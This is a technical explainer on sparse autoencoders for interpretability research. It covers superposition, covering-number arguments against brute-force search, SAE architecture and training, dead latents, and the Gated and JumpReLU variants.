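# Sparse Autoencoders and Dictionary Learning for Finding Interpretable Features in Neural Networks

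## Why directions in activation space cannot be searched one by one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one to split those states into parts that a person can understand. It belongs to dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe every item in a large collection as a sum of a few entries from a learned list. The wider field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the procedure that the weights carry out, so people have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning as the most popular way to take a network apart without labelled examples. Such a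 method is needed because of the geometry of a network's internal states.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (common words or fragments of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to this list, using information from the other tokens in the text. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one token position, and activation space is the set of all possible such vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers at each position and passes through 26 layers, according to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). Each layer contains a feed-forward part, the MLP, whose hidden units are called neurons.

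An activation of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a unit vector, which defines a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers. That sum measures how far an activation extends along the direction, and it can encode how strongly some property is present. A famous early example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason to think that features, the properties a network itself represents, correspond to directions. Later work also supports this idea. Simple classifiers can detect the sentiment of a text from activations, and pushing activations along a chosen direction (steering) changes what a model writes.

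The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as f(x) = A z(x), where x is a text and f(x) is its activation. Each of the M columns of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. The list z(x) records how strongly each feature is present, with no negative entries and at most K entries above zero. Every activation is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions out of many. Researchers have not settled how much of a real network fits this form. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all are, and report evidence against the strong version in some models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features occupy several dimensions.

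Even if the weak version holds, we still have to find out which directions matter. If every feature had its own neuron, we could just check the neurons one by one. Some neurons in image networks do seem to work like that, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. It also describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like these, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic. How common they are came into dispute in 2026.

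An MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature could lie along any direction. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment on word embeddings, where the situation is the same. If you transform all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that read them, the coordinates are completely different but the model behaves exactly as before.

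### Superposition

The leading explanation for why features don't line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

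Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The implications for language models are much less clear, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

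Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. Superposition remains a hypothesis with good circumstantial support. Sharkey and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether the idea is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

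If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer has more features than dimensions, and no one could have picked out the directions of those features in advance.

### The curse of dimensionality

The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality, usually when discussing how hard it is to learn a function over such a large space from limited data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah asks how a person could understand such a function without spending exponential time.

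Olah approaches this difficulty by comparing a network to a running computer program, whose memory is also a space of enormous dimension. Instead of listing every state the memory could be in, people who reverse-engineer software divide it into variables, work out what each variable stands for, and read the code as operations on those variables. A network's weights, like a program's code, are a finite description however many inputs they handle, but a weight can be interpreted only once one knows what it connects. The activations must therefore be decomposable into parts that people can understand separately.

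If each of the 2,304 coordinates is split into two ranges, high and low, the space has 2^2304 cells, more than 10^693. If the coordinates had separate meanings, a researcher could check each range of each coordinate on its own, for a total of 4,608 checks. Bricken and colleagues begin their case for sparse autoencoders with the same argument, writing that they see no way to "understand, search or enumerate such a space" unless it breaks into independent components.

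Someone has to find the components first. Could one just try directions until the good ones turn up?

### How many directions fit, and how many one would have to test

The number of features an activation space can hold depends on how much their directions may overlap. Overlap is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has d = 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions can all be at right angles to each other. If slight overlap is allowed, the limit is far higher, a fact that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) traces to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993.

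Picking directions at random is enough to get there. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, here 1/48, or 0.02. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates how many one can draw before some pair overlaps by more than a tolerance ε:

- For any given direction, the share of all directions that overlap with it by more than ε is about exp(−ε²d/2).
- Among N random directions the number of pairs grows as N².
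- A bad pair therefore becomes likely only once N approaches exp(ε²d/4).

With ε = 0.2, the exponent is 2,304 × 0.04 / 4 = 23.04, so N is about 10^10. Requiring even odds that no pair breaks the limit multiplies N by 0.83, a negligible change. About ten billion directions can therefore be drawn at random with every pair at least 78 degrees apart.

The figure is sensitive to the tolerance. At ε = 0.1, the same formula guarantees only about 317 random directions, fewer than the 2,304 perpendicular directions the axes provide. General theorems give weak lower bounds at these sizes. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) finds that the standard Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees only 13 directions with cosines below a third in 768 dimensions, even though 768 perpendicular ones exist. In the same space, Luisto puts the achievable number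 at a tolerance of 0.1 somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand.

Room for many directions also helps only if few features are active at once. With cosines of up to 0.2, five active features could in the worst case together make a sixth appear fully active when it isn't. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. The result supports superposition but describes only capacity, so the number of features Gemma-2-2B actually has must be found empirically. Those features are also unlikely to all be nearly perpendicular, since related features may overlap for good reason, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*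 (2026) finds for a small set of concepts with human ratings.

The second count is a covering count, and it is the one that rules out trial and error. Say a researcher would accept any direction within cosine 0.9 of a true feature, an angle θ of about 26 degrees. Each direction tested then accounts for a circular cap on the sphere of all directions, and covering the sphere requires at least as many tests as one over the share that a cap takes up. That share is less than half of sin(θ)^(d−1), so the number of tests is at least

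2 / sin(θ)^(d−1) = 2 / 0.436^2303, or more than 10^830.

This estimate is too low. *On some covering problems in geometry* (Naszódi, 2014) uses a sharper bound on the size of a cap, taken from Böröczky and Wintsche, which raises the total to about 10^832 tests. Even that is an underestimate, because it assumes the caps can cover the sphere without overlapping. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27. Accepting a cosine of 0.5, which is a poor match, would still require around 10^144 tests.

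Testing random directions would almost certainly fail to find a feature, even if the layer contained ten billion of them. Each direction would have less than one chance in 10^820 of landing within cosine 0.9 of any feature.

Worse, the searcher might not recognise a miss. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that the images which most excite a random direction in an image network share meaningful traits, much like the images that most excite a single unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in the language model BERT in 2021, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest on each direction and saw a pattern for 80% of 25 coordinates and 82% of 33 random directions, compared with 14% of 29 sets of random sentences. These samples are small, but a person searching by eye would still accept one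 of the first directions they tried.

### Letting the data narrow the search

Activations are spread unevenly across directions, but an exhaustive search treats all directions alike. Luisto found that the cosines between GPT-2's 768-dimensional token embeddings average 0.27, whereas those between random vectors would average zero and typically differ from it by about 0.04. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that in the residual streams of six language models with roughly 5,000 dimensions, thirty principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, accounted for 40 to 90% of the variation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that activations become lower-dimensional in the middle layers and partly expand again near the output.

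Such figures can be misleading. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in some models, one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in middle layers, and traced this to a few coordinates with very large values. Other models, without those outliers, needed hundreds of components.

Even the inputs a network actually meets are far too varied to list. Natural images fill much less than the space of all possible pixel patterns, but an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, and each such possibility adds dimensions. Olah once favoured the idea that one need only understand a network on the inputs it actually meets, but came to doubt it.

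The structure of the data also guides the search. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, the same directions must recur in different combinations across millions of activations. A learning procedure can start from arbitrary guesses and keep adjusting them so that a few at a time reproduce the activations better, without testing the other 10^830 candidates. This is roughly how a sparse autoencoder trains. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a shorter list of numbers is impossible in general, as Bricken and colleagues stress, and becomes possible only because nearly all of the strengths are zero. Principal component analysis does not use this sparsity and cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions, so under superposition it must miss most features. A good fit to the data does not by itself show that the network uses the directions found.

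### Why labelled probes do not solve the problem

An older method that works well uses labeled texts to find a direction without searching. Researchers label each text for a concept, such as whether it is happy, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space.

But probes can find only concepts that people were already looking for and could define precisely enough to build good data, which Sharkey and colleagues identify as a basic limit. Contrast-Consistent Search loosens this requirement by using consistency instead of labels to find an axis separating true from false statements, but it still needs data with clear positive and negative cases. A network that predicts text or protein structures may well represent things for which nobody has a word, and no list of probes would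 reveal which of them it is missing.

Even a successful probe shows only that the activations carry information about a concept. The network may not use that information, and checking whether it does requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along that direction and watching the output. The probe's direction may also differ from the one along which the network stores the feature. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". To put simple numbers on their example, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads "cat" perfectly, with no contribution from "happy", must be perpendicular to "happy", so it has the weights (1, −0.75). Its cosine with the "cat" direction is only 0.8, which is below the 0.9 standard of the covering count.

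If someone can name a concept and label examples of it, a probe is often the obvious tool. For other concepts, the task is to use unlabelled activations alone to learn a list of candidate directions short enough for people or machines to examine each one.

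## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

Neuroscientists used dictionary learning to explain vision long before anyone applied it to language models. Cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process images, respond roughly as they would if the brain represented natural scenes with only a few active cells at a time. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) extended this account to overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has dimensions. These elements overlap, so many combinations of them can describe the same image. Favoring sparse combinations resolves this ambiguity by using only the elements that the image needs. Each element's response then depends on which others already account for the image, so the code is not quite linear.

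### From images to language models

A dictionary learner is given many activations x from a network, each a list of n numbers. It has to find m directions of unit length and, for each x, the weights that make a few of those directions add up to x.

Classical methods alternate between the two unknowns, as Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *DB-KSVD*. They hold the directions fixed and look for sparse strengths, then hold the pattern of strengths fixed and improve the directions. Even the first step is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case, so people use approximate methods. One of these, matching pursuit, picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. For the second step, the K-SVD algorithm replaces each direction in turn with the one that best fits what the others leave unexplained.

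Researchers had applied dictionary learning to word embeddings by 2015. In one decomposition, the vector for "apple" is the sum of 0.22 times a direction for mobile phones and IT, 0.16 times one for "fruit", 0.11 times one for "organism", 0.09 times one for "dessert", and a remainder. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) moved from fixed word vectors to the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model. The researchers learned a single dictionary for all the layers, because a direction can persist from one layer to the next. An iterative solver then found the non-negative strength of each direction in each activation separately.

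Their direction 30 responded to the word "left". At BERT's input, the direction's top examples mixed several senses, such as a left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, the top examples all used "left" as a verb meaning "departed". A simple classifier that used only the direction's strength distinguished this verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. The dictionary had learned the direction without labels, so the classifier needed them only to set its cut-off. However, this is a single favourable example, and the researchers chose the test after seeing what the direction responded to.

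Running a solver on every activation is slow. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety lab Conjecture, tried a single neural network layer instead. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a first test on artificial activations built from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. The network recovered those directions, which slightly surprised the researchers, and *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports the same result. Results on activations from a small six-layer language model were unclear. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, and Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

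Two groups developed the method further in 2023. One was Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Sharkey supervised the other, which published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. A sparse autoencoder has to build the copy from only a few of its many hidden units, called latents. The word is deliberately neutral about whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that researchers still have to establish this.

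In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation x goes through three steps:

1. Centring: x̄ = x − b_d. The vector b_d holds n learned numbers and acts as a typical activation, which the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.
2. Encoding: f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e). The matrix W_e has m rows, one for each latent, and multiplying by it gives every latent a score for how well x̄ matches its row. The vector b_e adds one learned number to each score. ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero. The result f is a list of m activation values, one per latent.
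3. Decoding: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. The m columns of W_d are the directions d_1 to d_m, each of unit length. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, adds up the results and restores b_d. This gives x̂, the reconstruction.

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, n was 512 and m was 4,096, so the autoencoder had about 4.2 million parameters.

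Training adjusts all of them to minimise the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared error, which is the squared length of the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in f. Since ReLU leaves no negative values, this is simply the sum of the values. The number λ is set in advance and controls how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the n coordinates but sum the penalty over the latents, so the same λ gives the penalty a different relative weight in a paper that sums both.

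The aim is to keep L0, the average number of active latents, small. Slight changes in the latents' values leave this count the same, so gradient descent, which works by small changes, cannot minimize it directly. The L1 sum is a workable substitute, but penalizing it also pulls the values of active latents below their correct size.

The L1 penalty also affects which directions the dictionary learns. Suppose an activation has length 1. If the dictionary contains its exact direction, the coefficients of a perfect reconstruction have an L1 norm of 1. If the dictionary instead has two directions, one 45 degrees to each side, the reconstruction uses a coefficient of 0.71 on each, and the L1 norm is 1.41. The loss therefore falls when a dictionary column lines up with a direction along which many activations lie.

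The reconstruction error for an activation x is r = x − x̂. For each latent that is active on x, gradient descent moves d_i towards r in proportion to the latent's value. It also raises that value if 2 d_i · r exceeds λ and lowers it otherwise. Latents with a value of zero receive no update. Each direction therefore drifts towards what the activations that switch on its latent have in common, without anyone having to specify it.

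The unit-length rule prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, doubling every column and halving every value would cut the penalty in half and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Bricken and colleagues found that on toy problems whose data had an offset, the autoencoder failed unless it had the shared bias b_d. The encoder bias b_e works as a threshold. If a latent's encoder bias is −1, the latent stays at zero until its match with the input exceeds 1, so a weak match caused by an overlapping direction doesn't activate it.

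In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether the encoder and decoder should share a matrix. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both, with the decoder as the transpose of the encoder. This halves the memory and gives each latent a single, unambiguous direction. They saw no loss in quality on the residual stream, but some on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text, and had very similar decoder directions. Their encoder rows were less similar, which helped keep the three from firing on each other's inputs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. He argued that the decoder should match the feature's direction, while the encoder should detect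 the feature with as little interference as possible.

### An example with three directions in a plane

The smallest overcomplete dictionary has three directions in two dimensions. Let

- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

so that each is 120 degrees from the other two. The dot product of any pair is −0.5, and the three directions add up to zero. Suppose that these are the true feature directions, that training has found them, that the encoder rows are the same three vectors, and that all biases are zero.

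The activation x = 2·d1 has one feature present at strength 2. Its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact.

Other codes reconstruct x just as well. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to every entry leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and (2+t, t, t) is exact for any t ≥ 0. The squared error is zero for all of these codes, but the L1 penalty is 2 + 3t, which is lowest only at t = 0, so the penalty selects the sparsest code, (2, 0, 0).

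Now take x = d1 + d2, with two features present at strength 1 each. The dot product of x with d1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the dot product of d1 and d2 is −0.5. The dot product with d2 is also 0.5, and with d3 it is −1, so the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active but at half their true values, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

Training could repair this for these two inputs. If each encoder row shrinks to two-thirds of its length and each latent gets a bias of 2/3, the codes become (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), both correct. But the input d1 alone then gives (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), which activates all three latents when one would be enough. The right bias for this dictionary is a third of the total strength of the features present. That total changes from one input to the next, but each latent has only one fixed bias.

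A method that works on each input separately avoids this problem. On x = d1 + d2, matching pursuit first takes 0.5 of d1, then 0.75 of d2, then another 0.375 of d1. After four steps the coefficients are 0.875 and about 0.94, and they continue to approach (1, 1).

### Why researchers chose the weaker method

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods, ran into overfitting, and settled on the autoencoder knowing that it was weaker. They gave two reasons.

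One reason for using an autoencoder was scale. The researchers wanted to train on billions of activations to cover what a model learns from a large and varied body of text. An autoencoder trains in small batches, like any other network, and then encodes a new activation in a single pass. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) also notes that traditional dictionary learning methods worked well for repairing images but can take a lot of computation to run on new inputs.

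This reason is now somewhat weaker. Valentin and colleagues rewrote K-SVD to run in parallel and used it to learn 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B. This took about 8 minutes, while they estimated that the original algorithm would take more than 30 days. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionary beat the plain ReLU autoencoder on nearly everything except automated interpretation, which measures how well a language model's description of each latent predicts when that latent fires. It was broadly competitive with newer designs. For dictionaries of this size, using more data did not further improve the results on their proxy measures.

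Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical bound under which the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of directions. At that rate, a dictionary 32 times as wide would need about a thousand times the data, which would take 2.6 million activations back into the billions. They also acknowledge that their algorithm is harder to implement. On these tests, their very different search method found dictionaries similar in quality to the autoencoder's, which suggests that the autoencoder's simple encoder was not limiting its performance much.

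The other reason would hold even with a faster solver. Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", because a solver can read information in an activation that the network itself cannot. The network isn't solving an NP-hard problem at every layer. An autoencoder's encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should recover about as much as such a layer can.

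In the three-direction example, a neuron in the next layer that projects the activation onto d1 also gets 0.5 when both features are present. The solver recovers the true strength of 1, but the neuron doesn't receive that value, so 0.5 may be more relevant for explaining what the network does.

The argument from the encoder's resemblance to an MLP layer is arguably limited, because a transformer has many layers and could correct over several of them what a single layer gets wrong. The resemblance also concerns only what the two can compute in general. The loss contains no term for how later layers use an activation, so training can still produce latents that the network doesn't use. Because the loss omits these effects, Bricken and colleagues could use the effects on the model's output as an independent check. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders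 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They caution that although a shared encoder can miss the best sparse code for each input, finding better codes would not prove that they are the intended features.

### Collecting activations and training

Researchers first choose where to read the network's activations, either in the residual stream or at the output of one MLP or attention block, which shows only what that block contributes. Bricken and colleagues read the 512 neurons of the MLP layer in a one-layer transformer. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, read OpenAI's GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through its layers. They wanted a layer near the end, where many features should be available, but not so near that the network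 had specialised in predicting the next token.

The next step is to run the model on ordinary text and save its activations. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and saved the activations at 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in all. They shuffled the activations so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different passages. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps, on just over 8 billion activations, without repeating any. They found that avoiding repeats mattered, and that more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

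Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activations, with up to three passes over the data, and a run took less than an hour on one GPU. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 40 billion tokens. They rescaled every activation to length 1 before training so that a few very long activations could not dominate the squared error.

Researchers also have to choose m, the number of latents, without knowing in advance how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 latents, equal to the number of neurons, and 131,072, which is 256 times that number. Gao and colleagues reached 16 million latents on GPT-4. Large dictionaries need many parameters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion, more than many language models.

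The penalty λ is just as hard to choose. If it is too high, hardly any latents fire, and if it is too low, too many do. In Conjecture's experiments on artificial data, autoencoders recovered the true directions well over an almost tenfold range of λ, and wider dictionaries needed higher values. A low squared error was not enough to identify this range, because autoencoders with too small a λ reconstructed the data well but still got the directions wrong. A real model has no known directions to compare with. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the curve of accuracy against sparsity that would suggest where to set λ, but the curve was smooth.

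### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing. A latent that is zero on every input does not affect the reconstruction, so a small change to it does not affect the loss. It therefore gets no gradient, and training stops updating its encoder row and its direction.

Dead latents can waste most of a dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes had so many dead latents on MLP layers that the live ones no longer outnumbered the neurons, so the dictionary was not overcomplete in practice.

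Why do they die? Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the worst cases most latents are dead before training begins. They trained identical autoencoders on different models and got almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The difference lay in the average activation, μ. A latent's score on an input x is the sum of two parts:

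w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ),

where w is the latent's encoder row. The first part is the same for every input. Say one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the rest vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose row has +0.01 in that coordinate starts with a constant bonus of 10 and fires on everything. One with −0.01 starts at −10 and never fires at all.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. If that variation follows a bell curve, ReLU silences a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of latents from the start. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 4.26 comes from checking latents on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives about one latent in 100,000 at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 8, which is roughly the value in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3. As γ grows, the share approaches one half. Actual rates can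 be higher because these autoencoders kept only a fixed number of the highest scores, which could also silence latents that never ranked high enough. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with silencing by ReLU and 0.89 with silencing by the ranking.

In principle training can fix this, since b_d can learn to match μ and cancel the constant part, but it is slow. In artificial data with γ around 20, b_d had moved about 90% of the way to μ after two million steps, and with γ of 30 or more, only 50 to 70%. Starting b_d at the centre of the activations works better. This cut dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It also improved the latents. On ESM3, a dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts with centring, while one four times as large captured 73 without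 it. Centring failed on one of the models tested, the genomic model Evo1, whose activations vary almost entirely along four directions, so most latents have nothing to respond to. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions solved this.

Bricken and colleagues had already started b_d at the centre of their data, and they still lost latents along the way. They blamed, among other things, learning rates that were too high, batches that were too small and too many tokens from the same passage. Too large a sparsity penalty also kills latents. Their answer was resampling, which gives a dead latent a new starting point where the autoencoder is doing badly:

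1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the drawn activation to length 1 and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
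6. Clear the optimiser's stored record of past gradients for these weights.

The short encoder row makes the revived latent fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one it came from, so it does not disrupt the other latents. The loss still jumps at each resampling, and training breaks down if resampling happens too often. All four resamplings took place in the first tenth of the run. A later paper, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), restarts dead latents from the reconstruction error of a random activation instead of the activation itself, which points them directly toward what the dictionary is missing.

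Gao and colleagues avoided restarts by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term, which trains a selection of dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. This gives dead latents a gradient again, and only 7% of their 16 million latents ended up dead. Simon and colleagues found that the extra term does little for latents with permanently negative scores, because it also passes through a ReLU. On the worst models, it could not bring the share of dead latents below 75%.

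The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long one waits for them to fire. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without firing, whereas Bricken and colleagues wait 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports latents that count as dead but still fire occasionally. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on about one token in ten million. Almost none of these made sense to a reader, while almost all of the more frequent ones did, and more of the cluster died with longer training. In Nanda's replication no latent was dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

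## Rules for sparsity and the size and structure of the dictionary

The L1 penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also pulls the active ones below their correct values. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several designs from 2024 began as attempts to remove it.

### Shrinkage

Take a dictionary with one direction of unit length, and an activation that extends a distance a along it. If the latent has the value z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the L1 penalty is λz, so training minimises

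(a − z)² + λz.

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = a − λ/2.

If a is below λ/2, the best available value is zero and the latent stays off. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature of strength 1, which gets the value 0.5 when λ = 1. With the same λ, a feature of strength 10 gets 9.5 and one of strength 0.4 gets zero. Every feature that stays on loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share, and multiplying all the values by one factor cannot correct this.

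The effect persists in a real dictionary, where the directions overlap and the amounts vary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that plain autoencoders produced reconstructions smaller than the size that would minimise the squared error, and that the gap grew as λ rose. Gao and colleagues fixed the decoder and the set of active latents, then solved again for the best values, which were higher on average than the originals.

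The L1 penalty apparently leads to worse directions too, so correcting the values is not enough. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a plain autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the plain autoencoder and their new design.

### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

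A ReLU encoder uses one number to decide whether a latent is on and how strong it is. If the encoder bias is −1 to keep out weak matches, a match of 3 comes out as 2. The Gated design separates the two decisions:

f = 1[g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m), where g = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g.

The first factor is 1 or 0 for each latent, the second is the latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies them latent by latent. Each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g times a learned positive number, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The loss is

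‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖².

The penalty now applies to the gate and not to the strengths. A step from 0 to 1 passes no gradient back, so the third term trains the gate's positive scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

A Gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the plain autoencoders 50% more latents in their comparisons. On a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated version still reconstructed activations better at a given L0. At many sites it preserved the model's predictions equally well with half as many active latents. Raters who did not know which design a latent came from scored the Gated ones 0.13 higher for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2. The 90% interval was 0 to 0.26, so it is unclear whether Gated latents are easier to interpret.

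Because the two matrices share their directions, the gate amounts to a threshold on each latent's score. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, made the threshold explicit with an older activation function, JumpReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each latent has its own learned θ, and the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, counts active latents directly. In the example with one direction, an active latent now adds λ to the loss whatever its value. The best choice is z = a if a² exceeds λ and zero otherwise, so the penalty does not shrink the values of active latents.

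Gradient descent still cannot minimise this count on a single activation, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with θ. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs whose scores were just above it. Training therefore uses inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around θ to adjust it. If switching the latent off on these inputs would add less than λ to the squared error, θ rises. Otherwise, it falls.

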